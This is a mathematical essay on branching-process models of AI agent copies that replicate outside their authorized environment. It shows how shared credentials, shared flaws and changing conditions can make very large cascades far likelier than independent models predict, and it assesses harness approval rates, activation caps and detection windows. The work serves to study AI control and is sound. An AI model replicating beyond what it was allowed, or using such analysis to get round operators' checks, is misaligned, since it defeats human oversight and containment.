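# Correlated Replication of AI Copies and the Size of Cascades

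## What a branching model of spreading copies assumes

An AI model is a large file of numbers and the software that runs it. One file can run on many machines at once, and each running instance is a copy. Some copies work as agents, which issue commands on a computer, call online services and, where their tools allow it, start further copies of the same model. Much of this copying is part of ordinary work. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, describes a scenario in which a coding agent copies itself to handle large tasks in parallel. A small fraction of the copies start making copies outside the environment the operator authorized, and monitoring removes them fast enough that each starts fewer than one new copy on average.

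If each copy makes fewer than one new copy on average, the copies eventually die out. They can still become numerous first, and the average alone does not determine how likely that is. A cascade is a first copy and all its descendants, and the cascade size is the number of copies that ever existed in it. The mean spread, written $m$, is the average number of new copies that one copy makes. The tail is the probability that the cascade size exceeds some large number, such as 1,000 or 10,000.

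Two groups of copies can spread equally on average but have very different chances of a very large cascade, depending largely on whether the copies succeed and fail separately or together. Copies of one model run the same file, often on the same provider's servers and with the same credentials (the passwords and keys that open an account), and they may try to enter machines that all have the same weakness. The standard mathematical model of a cascade doesn't account for how these shared conditions can make copies succeed or fail together.

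### The Galton–Watson process

That standard model is the Galton–Watson process, which Francis Galton and Henry William Watson used in the 1870s to study the extinction of family names. It starts with one copy, which makes a random number of new copies: none with probability $p_0$, one with probability $p_1$, two with probability $p_2$, and so on. These probabilities form the offspring distribution, and its average is $m$. Each new copy then makes its own random number of copies, drawn from the same distribution independently of the other copies. The cascade ends when a generation makes no new copies.

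Each copy makes $m$ new ones on average, so generation $k$ contains $m^k$ copies on average. With $m = 0.9$, the tenth generation averages 0.35 copies and the fiftieth 0.005. A generation that exists at all contains at least one copy, so the chance that the cascade is still running after $k$ generations is at most $m^k$. Adding up the generations gives the expected cascade size:

$$1 + m + m^2 + m^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m} \qquad (m < 1).$$

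For $m = 0.9$ the sum is 10.

Extinction takes one more step. Let $\eta$ be the probability that a cascade dies out. If the first copy makes $j$ new copies, the cascade dies out only if all $j$ of the smaller cascades below it do, which has probability $\eta^j$. Averaging over $j$ gives

$$\eta = p_0 + p_1\eta + p_2\eta^2 + \dots$$

and the extinction probability is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. When $m$ is at most one, the only solution is $\eta = 1$, so the cascade dies out with certainty (leaving aside the degenerate case in which every copy makes exactly one). When $m$ is above one a smaller solution appears, and the cascade has some chance of growing forever. Mathematicians call the process subcritical for $m$ below one, critical at one and supercritical above it.

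The term $\eta^j$ assumes that the $j$ lines of descent die out independently. The chance that they all die out equals the product of their separate chances only if no common cause affects them.

### How large a subcritical cascade gets

The probability of each exact size follows from a counting argument. Suppose an investigator goes through a finished cascade of $n$ copies and writes down how many new copies each one made. The numbers must add up to $n-1$, because every copy except the first had a parent. Not every list with that sum describes a possible cascade, since the cascade might have run out of living copies before the end of the list. But if one rotates such a list, moving entries from the front to the back, exactly one of the $n$ rotations describes a cascade that lasts to the end. The size $T$ therefore satisfies

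$$P(T = n) = \frac{1}{n}\,P(X_1 + X_2 + \dots + X_n = n-1),$$

where $X_1, \dots, X_n$ are independent draws from the offspring distribution. Van der Hofstad's lecture notes *Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (2013) prove this for any offspring distribution.

A common choice is the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of successes when a copy makes very many attempts, each with a small chance and each independent of the rest. The sum of $n$ such numbers is again Poisson, with mean $mn$, and the formula becomes

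$$P(T = n) = \frac{e^{-mn}(mn)^{n-1}}{n!}.$$

This is the Borel distribution, after the French mathematician Émile Borel. *Susceptibility in subcritical random graphs* (2008) cites it as the well-known size law for a Galton–Watson process with Poisson offspring. Stirling's approximation for $n!$ shows how it behaves for large $n$:

$$P(T = n) \approx \frac{1}{m\sqrt{2\pi}}\; n^{-3/2}\; e^{-In}, \qquad I = m - 1 - \ln m.$$

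The factor $n^{-3/2}$ falls slowly, as a power of size. The factor $e^{-In}$ falls exponentially at the decay rate $I$, but it has little effect until $n$ is comparable to $1/I$, the cut-off size. Large cascades below the cut-off are uncommon but unremarkable, and cascades well above it almost never occur. A tail that falls exponentially beyond some size is called a light tail. At $m = 1$ the decay rate is zero and only the power remains, so the chance of exceeding a given size falls like one over the square root of that size. This is called a power-law tail.

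The running example is $m = 0.9$, for which the decay rate is $0.9 - 1 - \ln 0.9 = 0.00536$ and the cut-off size is about 187. About 41% of cascades end with the first copy, and the median size is 2. A minority of larger cascades raises the mean to 10. About 17% of cascades exceed 10 copies, 1.7% exceed 100, and 1 in 100,000 exceeds 1,000. The probability of exceeding 10,000 is $4 \times 10^{-28}$, which is effectively zero. The table compares these figures with those for other values of $m$, all computed from the Borel distribution.

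| Mean spread $m$ | Expected size | Cut-off size | Chance of exceeding 1,000 | Chance of exceeding 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 43 | $6 \times 10^{-14}$ | $7 \times 10^{-106}$ |
| 0.9 | 10 | 187 | 1 in 100,000 | $4 \times 10^{-28}$ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 19,900 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 600 |
| 1 | infinite | none | 1 in 40 | 1 in 125 |

The probability drops sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 copies because the larger cascade requires a much more unusual deviation from the average. At $m = 0.9$, the members of a cascade of 1,000 copies must make 999 new copies, when the expected number is 900. The standard deviation of that total is 30, so the excess is 3.3 standard deviations, which happens occasionally. In a cascade of 10,000, the members must make 9,999 new copies, when the expected number is 9,000. The standard deviation is only 95, so the excess is more than ten standard deviations. The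 required excess grows in proportion to the number of copies, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root. This makes the tail light, and it happens because independent copies that replicate more than average are largely offset by those that replicate less.

It also needs a condition on how many new copies a single copy can start. *The evolution of subcritical Achlioptas processes* (2012), a paper on random graphs, gives the general result that the size of a subcritical cascade has an exponentially falling tail if the number of new copies per parent does too. Poisson offspring meet this condition easily. If one copy had a small but non-negligible chance of starting ten thousand others, the cascade could be enormous after a single step, even if everything else were independent.

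The table also shows that the tail depends strongly on the mean spread $m$. When $m$ is near one, the decay rate is roughly $(1-m)^2/2$, so shrinking the gap between $m$ and one tenfold makes the cut-off about a hundred times larger. Increasing $m$ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the chance of a cascade larger than 10,000 from $4 \times 10^{-28}$ to 1 in 600. Knowing the mean spread only to within a tenth therefore reveals almost nothing about the tail, even if the copies are independent. Any study of dependence also has to hold the mean spread fixed, or it will attribute the effect of a slightly higher mean to dependence.

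### Where independence enters

The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Branching process* defines these models by the "fundamental assumption" that individual particles reproduce independently of one another. In the basic version, according to the reference notes *Branching Processes*, the offspring distribution is fixed and the numbers of offspring are independent across time-steps and lineages. Using a Poisson distribution adds the assumption that one parent's copies arise independently of one another. The assumptions of independence between copies of one parent, between copies alive at the same time, and between generations can each fail in an obvious way when the particles are copies of one AI model.

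*Between copies of one parent.* A Poisson offspring distribution suits a parent that starts its copies one at a time, with each attempt succeeding or failing independently. An agent with access to a cloud account may instead submit a single request for nine machines, one per copy. If the provider grants all nine one time in ten and none otherwise, the parent still makes 0.9 copies on average, as in the running example. Many copies that start together from one parent or one event are called a burst. The Galton–Watson process allows any offspring distribution, so the general size formula above still holds when a burst comes from a single parent, but the Borel distribution and the cut-off of 187 no longer apply.

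*Between copies alive at the same time.* Suppose 100 copies are running, each with Poisson offspring and $m = 0.9$. If they are independent, the next generation has 90 copies give or take about 9.5, and the chance that it reaches 200 is around $10^{-23}$. Now suppose the opposite extreme, in which one random draw decides for all of them: every copy makes no new copies, or every copy makes one, or every copy makes two. The average is still 90. But the chance that the population at least doubles is now the chance that a single Poisson number with mean 0.9 comes out at two or more, which is 23%. Nothing about any individual copy has changed. Real copies will sit somewhere between the extremes, and what pushes them toward the shared draw is whatever they have in common: a stolen credential that opens every account or, once the owner revokes it, none of them; or a shared flaw, meaning a weakness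 that many target machines, or many of the copies themselves, have in common. (Dependence can also run the other way. When copies compete for a small stock of free machines, one copy's success makes another's less likely, which should hold the cascade back.)

The basic process assumes that the offspring distribution stays the same from one generation to the next. On real networks, all the copies in a generation share an environment, which includes network defenses, prices and available machines, and that environment can change. If a defender installs a patch, or a provider lowers the price of computing for a weekend, this changes the mean spread, $m$, for every living copy at once. Branching in a changing environment has a separate mathematical theory, in which "subcritical" no longer means simply that the average of $m$ is below one.

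These sources of dependence overlap. A change in the environment correlates the outcomes of all the copies alive in that generation, and an unrepaired flaw correlates the outcomes of later generations too. The sources differ mostly in whether the common cause lasts for one launch, one generation or the life of the cascade. The duration matters a good deal for the mathematics because good luck that ends with the generation has much less time to compound than good luck that persists.

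### The independent model in current work on AI agents

*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) applies this simple model to AI agents. Most of the paper concerns networks whose connections change over time, but one section considers an agent that can start further agents with the same tools. The agent runs inside a harness, software that passes on its requests and grants or refuses them. Each agent makes $b$ attempts to start another, and the harness approves each attempt independently with probability $p$. The mean spread is then $m = bp$, and the threshold is an approval rate of $1/b$. If each agent makes eight attempts, for instance, the process stays subcritical as long as the harness approves each attempt with a probability below $1/8$.

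Takashita simulated the process and counted a run as an escape if the population reached 100,000 agents. At $m = 0.9$ no run escaped, whether agents made two, four or eight attempts. At $m = 1.1$ the escape rates were 33%, 23% and 21% respectively. For two attempts, $p = 0.55$ and the extinction equation is $\eta = (0.45 + 0.55\eta)^2$. Its smaller solution is 0.669, which gives a 33.1% chance of survival, compared with 32.9% in the simulation.

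With $m$ fixed at 1.1, the escape rate falls as $b$ rises. More attempts, each with a lower chance of success, make the number of offspring more variable, and a more variable process is more likely to die out in its first few generations. (For Poisson offspring, the limit of very many attempts, the survival probability is 17.6%.) Below the threshold, greater variability instead raises the cut-off in cascade size. At $m = 0.9$, the general size formula gives a cut-off of about 100 for two attempts, 165 for eight and 187 for Poisson offspring. So even when every approval is independent, the mean spread alone does not determine how likely large cascades are.

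The zero at $m = 0.9$ provides very little evidence about agents. Under the paper's assumptions, the chance that a cascade with eight attempts per agent reaches 100,000 is below $10^{-260}$, so any feasible simulation would return zero. The runs confirm that the code matches the algebra, which is also how Takashita presents them. He writes that the spawning model "adds nothing to branching theory" and that its contribution is to identify the harness's approval rate with the parameter that determines whether a cascade dies out or grows. That is useful because an operator who refuses most requests may feel in control, and the calculation shows that they are not if $bp$ is above one.

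The policy conclusion goes further: "Below the threshold, denial is unnecessary; above it, denial is insufficient." The claim about denial below the threshold depends on independence. Takashita lists this assumption among the paper's limitations and notes that a harness that remembers its refusals would violate it. A harness without memory could also violate it if agents running the same model word their requests similarly and the harness applies one fixed rule to them. A wording that passes once will then probably pass every time. An approval rate measured across many deployments would hide this, because it would average deployments where nearly everything passes with deployments where nearly nothing does.

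The paper's other safeguard, a cap on total activations, is more robust. With $m = 2$, about 90% of populations escape without a limit, but a cap of 4,096 contained every run. This is true almost by definition, since a population cannot reach 100,000 on 4,096 activations. The result therefore does not depend on how the approvals relate to one another. A cap that the operator can enforce limits cascade size directly, whereas an approval rate limits it only through the branching model. Cadotte also starts from a branching process, but then considers random shocks to reproduction that depend on earlier shocks.

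An operator who watched only averages might never notice that the independence assumption had failed. Averages add up in the same way whether or not the quantities are independent. If copies alive at the same time share their luck, but each generation's luck is fresh and unrelated to how many copies are alive, then generation $k$ still has $m^k$ copies on average and the expected cascade size at $m = 0.9$ is still 10. (When conditions persist from one generation to the next, even this can fail.)

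An expected size of 10 limits how likely very large cascades can be. If more than 1 cascade in 1,000 reached 10,000 copies, those cascades alone would push the average above 10. So the probability of a cascade that large is at most 1 in 1,000. The independent model puts it at $4 \times 10^{-28}$, more than twenty orders of magnitude lower, and the average does not determine where in that range a real population of copies falls. The remaining question is how dependence changes the probability of very large cascades when the average spread is held fixed.

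## Theory: shared conditions that change from one generation to the next

Since the 1960s, probabilists have closely studied branching processes in a random environment, which Smith and Wilkinson introduced as a generalization of the Galton–Watson process. The members of a generation are dependent because they all share one environment, which changes at random from one generation to the next.

*Limit theorems for weakly subcritical branching processes in random environment* (Afanasyev, Böinghoff and colleagues, 2010) gives the standard definition. Each generation gets a random environment that doesn't depend on earlier environments or on how many copies are running. The environment sets the offspring distribution, and so the mean spread $m$, for every copy in that generation. Each copy then draws its number of new copies from that distribution, independently of the others. The copies are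 therefore independent to someone who knows the current environment, but correlated to someone who doesn't, because one copy's success is evidence of conditions that help the others.

Suppose $m$ is 0.5 in a bad generation and 1.3 in a good one, each with probability one half, and the offspring are Poisson in both cases. The average $E[m]$ is 0.9 and the expected cascade size is 10, as in the running example for independent copies. But if 100 copies are running, the next generation has about 50 or about 130 copies, and rarely close to the 90 that independent copies would produce.

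### Why extinction depends on the average logarithm

Given the sequence of environments, the expected size of generation $n$ is the product $m_1 m_2 \cdots m_n$. A product of many random factors typically ends up far from its average. With a harsher pair of equally likely values, 0.5 and 1.6, $E[m]$ is 1.05, so the expected population after 100 generations is $1.05^{100}$, about 130. But a good generation followed by a bad one multiplies the population by $1.6 \times 0.5 = 0.8$, so a history with fifty of each multiplies it by $0.8^{50}$, about 1/70,000. The average of 130 comes almost entirely from rare histories with many more good generations than bad.

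Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum,

$$\log(m_1 m_2 \cdots m_n) = \log m_1 + \log m_2 + \dots + \log m_n,$$

which mathematicians call the associated random walk. By the law of large numbers, the sum divided by $n$ approaches $E[\log m]$. If that average is negative, the sum drifts to minus infinity and the product goes to zero. The chance that any copy is alive in generation $n$, given the environments, is at most the product, so the cascade dies out with certainty. It does so even when $E[m]$ exceeds one, as with 0.5 and 1.6, where $E[\log m]$ is $-0.11$. The logarithm of the average, $\log E[m]$, is positive there and gives the wrong answer about extinction. In a random environment, "subcritical" therefore means that $E[\log m]$ is below zero.

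When $m$ takes the values 0.5 and 1.3, $E[\log m]$ is $-0.215$, so in a typical history the population shrinks by about 19% per generation, compared with 10% when $m$ is always 0.9. The chance that the first copy makes no new copies is 44%, compared with 41% when $m$ is constant. Small cascades are therefore slightly more common than with independent copies, but the average size is the same, so large cascades contribute more to that average.

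### A power law for the largest generation

How much more weight depends on a number that solves the equation

$$E[m^\kappa] = 1, \qquad \kappa > 0.$$

The left side equals one at $\kappa = 0$. As $\kappa$ increases, it first falls, because $E[\log m]$ is negative, and later rises again if $m$ sometimes exceeds one. The solution is the value of $\kappa$ where the left side returns to one. This value is greater than one when $E[m]$ is below one.

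V. I. Afanasyev of the Steklov Institute in Moscow proved that, if such a $\kappa$ exists for a subcritical process that starts from one individual, then

$$P(\text{the population ever exceeds } x) \approx c\,x^{-\kappa}$$

for large $x$, with some positive constant $c$. The result appeared in a 2001 paper on the maximum of a subcritical process, and Buraczewski and Dyszewski (2017), in *Precise large deviation estimates for branching process in random environment*, restate it. It comes with technical conditions. Basrak and Kevei (2020), in *Limit Theorems for Branching Processes with Immigration in a Random Environment*, use the theorem in a setting where the number of new copies per parent must not itself have too heavy a tail, a requirement that Poisson and geometric offspring satisfy. They also require that the possible values of $\log m$ are not all whole multiples of one number, as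 they would be for $m$ equal to 0.5 or 2. (For their own model, which lets new lineages keep arriving, they show that such multiples put a periodic wobble on the power law without changing its exponent.) The values 0.5 and 1.3 pass this test, since no whole power of 1.3 is a power of two.

A short argument shows where the exponent comes from. Let $M_n$ be the product $m_1 \cdots m_n$. Each generation multiplies $M_n^\kappa$ by a factor whose average is exactly one, so $M_n^\kappa$ behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one unit and can't go into debt has at most a $1/y$ chance of ever reaching $y$ units. Setting $y = x^\kappa$ gives a chance of at most $x^{-\kappa}$ that $M_n$ ever reaches $x$. The actual population follows $M_n$ closely once it is large, because the independent random variation among many copies averages out. Buraczewski and Dyszewski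 give the same heuristic for their proofs, that an unusually large population comes from an unusual environment and the details of the offspring distribution matter little.

One can also count good generations. A straight run of $n$ of them has probability $2^{-n}$ and multiplies the population by about $1.3^n$. To reach size $x$ the run must last $\ln x / \ln 1.3$ generations, and its probability is then $x^{-2.64}$. Runs with a few bad generations mixed in take longer to reach $x$, but there are many more of them, and including them lowers the exponent to the solution of

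$$\tfrac12\left(0.5^\kappa + 1.3^\kappa\right) = 1,$$

which is $\kappa \approx 2.20$.

One lucky draw of the shared environment helps every copy replicate, so the number of lucky draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the cascade size. A few dozen are enough to reach a size of 10,000. With independent copies, the number needed grows with the size itself.

### The exponent in numbers

At $\kappa = 2.20$, a tenfold increase in size reduces the tail probability by a factor of $10^{2.20}$, or about 160. If this rate already holds at 1,000 copies, a cascade of more than 10,000 copies is about 160 times rarer than one of more than 1,000. With independent copies at $m = 0.9$, the larger cascade is about $10^{22}$ times rarer.

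The exponent depends on how much $m$ varies between generations. The table keeps the average of $m$ at 0.9 and changes the gap between bad and good generations, which remain equally likely.

| $m$ in bad and good generations | $\kappa$ | Factor by which the tail falls per tenfold increase in size, for large sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 (independent copies) | none | grows without limit; about $10^{22}$ from 1,000 to 10,000 |
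| 0.7 and 1.1 | 6.8 | 6 million |
| 0.6 and 1.2 | 3.3 | 1,800 |
| 0.5 and 1.3 | 2.2 | 160 |
| 0.4 and 1.4 | 1.7 | 55 |
| 0.2 and 1.6 | 1.35 | 22 |

What separates the rows is the variability of $m$ between generations. If $\log m$ follows a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the equation for $\kappa$ has an exact solution, and with $E[m]$ held at 0.9 it is

$$\kappa = 1 + \frac{0.21}{\sigma^2}.$$

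A standard deviation of 0.1 in $\log m$, or swings of roughly 10% in $m$, gives an exponent of 22. A power law that steep is hard to tell from a light tail. A standard deviation of 0.5 gives an exponent of 1.8.

Only the shared part of the variation matters in this formula. When copies in the same generation differ in success for individual reasons, those differences are part of the offspring distribution and largely cancel out in a large population. Finding that copies vary widely in success is therefore not enough to show a heavy tail. A study would need to show that the average success of all copies rises and falls from one generation to the next.

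### From the largest generation to the whole cascade

Afanasyev's theorem concerns the size of the largest generation, whereas cascade size is the total over all generations. Buraczewski and Dyszewski state a power law with the same exponent for the total number of individuals that ever lived. They attribute it to arguments by Afanasyev and by Kesten, Kozlov and Spitzer rather than proving it separately.

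The exponent is easy to check when $E[m]$ is below one. The cascade is at least as large as its largest generation, so its tail can't fall faster than $x^{-\kappa}$. Buraczewski and Dyszewski bound the moments of the generation sizes, and adding up their bounds shows that the average of $(\text{cascade size})^p$ is finite for every $p$ below $\kappa$, so the tail falls at least as fast as $x^{-p}$ for each such $p$. Together, these bounds leave $\kappa$ as the only possible exponent, but they don't show that the tail approaches a constant times $x^{-\kappa}$.

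The constant matters in practice because the exponent alone does not give a probability. For the example with 0.5 and 1.3, elementary calculations give upper and lower bounds on the chance of exceeding 10,000 copies. The average squared cascade size is about 6,300, compared with 1,000 for independent copies, so by Chebyshev's inequality the chance is at most $6{,}300 / 10{,}000^2$, or about 1 in 16,000. The lower bound comes from cascades that begin with thirty good generations in a row, which happens about once in a billion times. A cascade then has a 42% chance of surviving the whole run, and the survivors contain about 27,000 copies on average, so the chance of exceeding 10,000 is at least about $10^{-10}$.

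These limits leave a wide range, from $10^{-10}$ to 1 in 16,000. Even the lower limit is more than seventeen orders of magnitude above the $4 \times 10^{-28}$ for independent copies. The upper limit is one sixteenth of the 1 in 1,000 bound that follows from the average size alone.

In *High level subcritical branching processes in a random environment* (2013), Afanasyev showed that if a process ever exceeds a large population $x$, it takes about $\ln x / E[m^\kappa \log m]$ generations to do so, then about $\ln x / |E[\log m]|$ more to die out. If $m$ is 0.5 or 1.3 with equal probability, the climb to a population of 10,000 takes about 58 generations and the decline about 43. During the climb, roughly 89% of generations are good instead of the usual half, and the population grows by about 17% per generation. If a generation lasts an hour, the climb takes almost two and a half days. Someone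 counting running copies could therefore see the cascade coming, though for most of the climb it would look like the many smaller runs that die out.

### Weakly, intermediately and strongly subcritical processes

Mathematicians divide subcritical processes in a random environment into three classes, according to how they manage to survive for a long time. Vatutin and Zheng (2011), in *Subcritical branching processes in random environment without Cramer condition*, summarize the definitions, which come down to the sign of $E[m \log m]$. A process is strongly subcritical if this average is negative, intermediately subcritical if it is zero, and weakly subcritical if it is positive. (The average weights each environment by $m$, so it gives good generations more influence than $E[\log m]$ does.)

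In the weakly subcritical case, a process that has survived many generations has usually been through a long favourable stretch. According to Afanasyev, Böinghoff and colleagues, the population first grows exponentially, as a supercritical one would, then rises and falls with the environment, and becomes small again only near the end. In the strongly subcritical case, according to Vatutin and Zheng, long survival is associated with an environment that still declines, but less steeply than usual.

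The classes also differ when several copies start together. Bansaye (2008), in *Surviving particles for subcritical branching processes in random environment*, proved that in the strongly and intermediately subcritical cases the chance of long survival is proportional to the number of starting copies, and that if the population survives, only one of those copies still has descendants. Neither result holds in the weakly subcritical case, where a favourable environment can allow several lineages to survive together, and starting with ten copies does not make long survival ten times as likely.

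For 0.5 and 1.3, $E[m \log m]$ is about $-0.003$, so the process is strongly subcritical, but only by a small margin. The pair 0.5 and 1.6 is weakly subcritical, as is every subcritical process with $E[m]$ above one. Even a strongly subcritical process can produce large cascades, because the classes describe survival to a distant generation, while the power law for size needs only a positive $\kappa$, which can exist in all three classes.

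### When good generations are not good enough

The power law depends on $m$ exceeding one in some generations. If it never does, neither does $m^\kappa$, so the average of $m^\kappa$ is below one for every positive $\kappa$ (unless $m$ always equals one) and the equation has no solution. Shared conditions still correlate the copies in that case, but Afanasyev's theorem doesn't apply.

Suppose $m$ is 0.85 in bad generations and 0.95 in good ones, again with an average of 0.9 and Poisson offspring. Such a cascade can't have a heavier tail than one in which every generation is good, which is a cascade of independent copies with $m = 0.95$. Under the Borel distribution, the chance that a cascade with $m = 0.95$ exceeds 10,000 copies is about $7 \times 10^{-10}$. So the tail remains light, although it may be far above the figure for a constant 0.9. An operator who could guarantee that $m$ stays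 below some level under one, even in the most favourable conditions, would rule out the power law. This is a much stronger guarantee than keeping the average below one.

At the opposite extreme is the critical case, in which the random walk has no drift in either direction and, if the average exists, $E[\log m] = 0$. Afanasyev had treated it earlier, in *On the maximum of a critical branching process in a random environment* (1999), for offspring distributions of a particular form called linear-fractional, which includes the geometric distribution. Under some further conditions, both the largest generation and the total size exceed $x$ with a probability of about

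$$\frac{c}{\ln x}.$$

For independent copies at $m = 1$, the chance that the total size exceeds $x$ falls like $1/\sqrt{x}$. Raising $x$ from 1,000 copies to a million divides that chance by about 32. In a critical random environment, the same increase only halves the chance, because size again enters through its logarithm. The random walk has to climb to height $\ln x$ before it falls far enough below zero for the population to die out, and a walk without drift that starts near the bottom reaches height $h$ first with a probability of about $1/h$.

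By the same argument, critical cascades last longer when copies share changing conditions. *Criticality for branching processes in random environment* (Afanasyev, Geiger and colleagues, 2005) shows that the chance of surviving $n$ generations is proportional to the chance that the walk stays at or above zero for that long. When $\log m$ has finite variance, this chance falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$, whereas for independent copies at $m = 1$ the chance of survival falls like $1/n$.

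However, the two critical cases have different mean spreads. If $m$ varies and $\log m$ averages zero, then $E[m]$ exceeds one. If $m$ is 0.5 or 2 with equal probability, $E[m]$ is 1.25, and a population of independent copies with that mean spread could grow forever. Part of the difference between $1/\ln x$ and $1/\sqrt{x}$ therefore comes from the higher mean rather than from dependence.

### A single extraordinary generation

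In all the examples so far, a large cascade needs many good generations. The mechanism changes if a single generation can be extraordinarily good. Foss, Korshunov and Palmowski (2020), in *Branching processes with immigration in atypical random environment*, study environments in which $\log m$ is long-tailed, meaning roughly that once $\log m$ is very large, it is almost as likely to be larger still by any fixed amount. Their model has geometric offspring and one newcomer in each generation. For any fixed generation $n$, they prove that

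$$P(Z_n > x) \approx n\,P(m > x)$$

for large $x$, where $Z_n$ is the population in generation $n$. (The result for $n$ above one needs a slightly stronger condition on the tail.) In words, the population is enormous if one of the $n$ generations drew an enormous $m$, and the probability is simply the sum over those $n$ opportunities.

They call this the principle of a single atypical environment. For subcritical processes, and under further conditions on the tail, they show that if the population exceeds a very large $x$, then almost certainly it was modest until one generation had an extreme $m$, after which the environment returned to normal and the population declined at its usual rate. The earlier that generation was, the larger its $m$ must have been to offset the decline since then. Vatutin and Zheng found that when $\log m$ has a power-law tail but finite variance, a subcritical process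 that survives for a long time also does so because of one big jump near the start.

The population would go from a handful of copies to its maximum in one generation, unlike the 58-generation climb above, with no earlier growth to warn observers.

But this behaviour requires an extreme environment. A normally distributed $\log m$ isn't heavy-tailed enough. A long-tailed $\log m$ makes $E[m^\kappa]$ infinite for every positive $\kappa$, including $\kappa = 1$, so the mean spread $E[m]$ is infinite. The result therefore can't show what dependence adds at a mean spread of 0.9. It is more useful as a warning about measurement. Even when $E[m]$ is infinite, the average over any finite record is finite and may stay well below one for years before the first extreme generation.

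### New cascades that keep arriving

A model that many organizations run starts more than one cascade. New first copies, which mathematicians call immigrants, keep appearing, and all the cascades in progress face the same environment. This version of the process comes from work on a different problem. In *A limit law for random walk in a random environment*, Kesten, Kozlov and Spitzer (1975) studied a particle that steps left or right along a line, with the odds at each point set at random in advance. The particle's backward steps form a branching process in a random environment, with one immigrant per generation.

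Their assumptions, as Foss and colleagues restate them, put $E[m]$ at one or more and hence $\kappa$ at one or less, which excludes the case of $E[m] = 0.9$. Basrak and Kevei drop that restriction. They let the number of arrivals vary too, and prove that the population settles into a stationary distribution (one that no longer changes over time) with a power-law tail,

$$P(X > x) \approx C x^{-\kappa},$$

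where $X$ is the number of copies running at a given moment. The exponent is the same $\kappa$ as for a single cascade. With one new cascade per generation and $m$ equal to 0.5 or 1.3, an average of 10 copies are running at any time, counting the newcomers, and the chance of finding more than $x$ falls like $x^{-2.2}$. A steady stream of small cascades does not average out into a predictable total, because good generations enlarge all of them simultaneously.

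Shared conditions also limit what an operator can learn from experience. A thousand cascades observed during the same fifty generations provide a thousand samples of the copies' individual luck but only fifty of the environment. About one such period in 30 has at least 32 bad generations, and an operator who measured the mean spread during that period, weighting generations equally, would get about 0.79 or less. The operator would seem to have plenty of data, but almost none of it would be informative about the variation of $m$ that determines the exponent.

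### What the theorems leave out

All of these results describe the limit as $x$ grows, and they assume that copies never run out of machines. If only 50,000 machines are within reach, a generation can't exceed 50,000 copies, and $m$ will start to fall well before that, as copies compete for the remaining machines. The power law can then hold only over a middle range of sizes, where cascades are large enough that the details of individual reproduction don't matter but small enough that machines aren't scarce. The theorems don't establish where this range begins, so the factor of 160 between 1,000 and 10,000, which applies the limiting rate at moderate sizes, could be off by a good deal.

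These results usually don't give the constants either. Basrak and Kevei point out that their $C$ is only implicit, apart from special cases, because its formula contains the distribution whose tail it describes. The exception they name is $\kappa = 1$, where $C$ can be computed. Someone who knew the offspring distributions and the probability of each environment could estimate the constant by simulation, but nobody has measured these inputs for AI copies.

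The model assumes that conditions in each generation are independent of the past, which leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. Conditions often persist, so a good generation makes another more likely, and long runs are more common than they would be with coin tosses. Defenders also react to what they see. In the model, the chance of another good generation is one half whether ten copies are running or ten thousand, but an operator who noticed thousands of unexpected copies would presumably revoke credentials and shut down accounts. If a defender could hold $m$ at 0.9 from the moment 500 copies were running, the number of copies would tend to fall, and those 500 would have about 4,500 further descendants on average. The defender would have to notice in time and have a measure that still works at that scale. There would be dozens of generations to do this during the slow climb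 in the example with 0.5 and 1.3, but none if the growth came in a single extraordinary generation.

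## Theory: a flaw or credential shared for the whole life of a cascade

In the previous section, the environment was redrawn every generation, but many shared causes last longer. If a thousand servers run the same unpatched software, a copy that can enter one of them today can probably enter the others next week. A stolen credential works until someone revokes it.

### A mean spread drawn once and kept

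Suppose again that $m$ is 0.5 or 1.3 with equal probability, but a single draw at the start now fixes $m$ for every copy in the cascade. A draw of 0.5 gives an ordinary cascade of independent copies with an expected size of 2. A draw of 1.3 gives a growing cascade, which has a 42% chance of avoiding extinction. About 21% of all cascades therefore keep growing until they run out of machines. When each generation draws its own $m$ from the same two values, every cascade dies out.

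The tail is the average of the two separate tails:

$$P(\text{size} > x) = \tfrac12 P_{0.5}(\text{size} > x) + \tfrac12 P_{1.3}(\text{size} > x).$$

For large $x$ the first term vanishes and the second levels off at 21%. Few cascades end at intermediate sizes. Those that draw 1.3 but die out mostly do so early, and their cut-off size is only 27. A cascade that has reached several hundred copies has almost certainly drawn 1.3 and will almost certainly keep growing.

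The flaw can be much rarer than this. Suppose 1% of cascades start with a flaw that lets them into most of the machines they try, so their $m$ is 1.9, while the rest have an $m$ of 0.89. The average is still 0.90. A cascade with the flaw has a 77% chance of never dying out, so about 0.8% of all cascades never stop. At $m = 1.9$, a surviving cascade has 10,000 copies running after about 14 generations, compared with about 32 at $m = 1.3$ and 58 for the climb through changing conditions in the previous section. Better defences against ordinary cascades would not change the 0.8%, even if they lowered $m$ from 0.89 to 0.5.

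Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, describes a similar floor on the risk of a catastrophe. In Wang's branching model, agents start further agents and pass some of them the authority to take irreversible actions. Each agent with that authority causes a catastrophe with a small probability $p$, independently of the others. If such an agent passes its authority to fewer than one other on average, the chance of any catastrophe is roughly proportional to $p$ when $p$ is small. With an average of 0.9 and $p$ at 1 in 10,000, it is about 1 in 1,000. Wang then supposes that all the agents share a defect with probability $\gamma$, and that the defect always causes a catastrophe. The total risk becomes

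$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)R,$$

where $R$ is the risk without the defect. Making individual agents safer reduces $R$, but the total can't fall below $\gamma$. Wang gives no estimate of $\gamma$.

The two cascade examples have the same $E[m]$ as the independent case, 0.9, but a larger expected size. With $m$ fixed at 0.5 or 1.3, the tenth generation averages about 7 copies, compared with 0.35 for independent copies, and later generations average more. Without a limit on machines, the expected size is infinite. The 21% therefore reflects growth in half of the cascades as well as dependence between copies. The average of 0.9 weights each cascade equally. Weighting each copy equally would give an average close to 1.3, because the growing cascades contain nearly all the copies.

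For a comparison at an expected size of 10, $m$ must stay below one. If $m$ is 0.5 or 0.944 with equal probability, the expected sizes are 2 and 18, which average 10. The chance of exceeding 10,000 copies is then about $10^{-11}$, which is far above the $4 \times 10^{-28}$ in the running example but still negligible.

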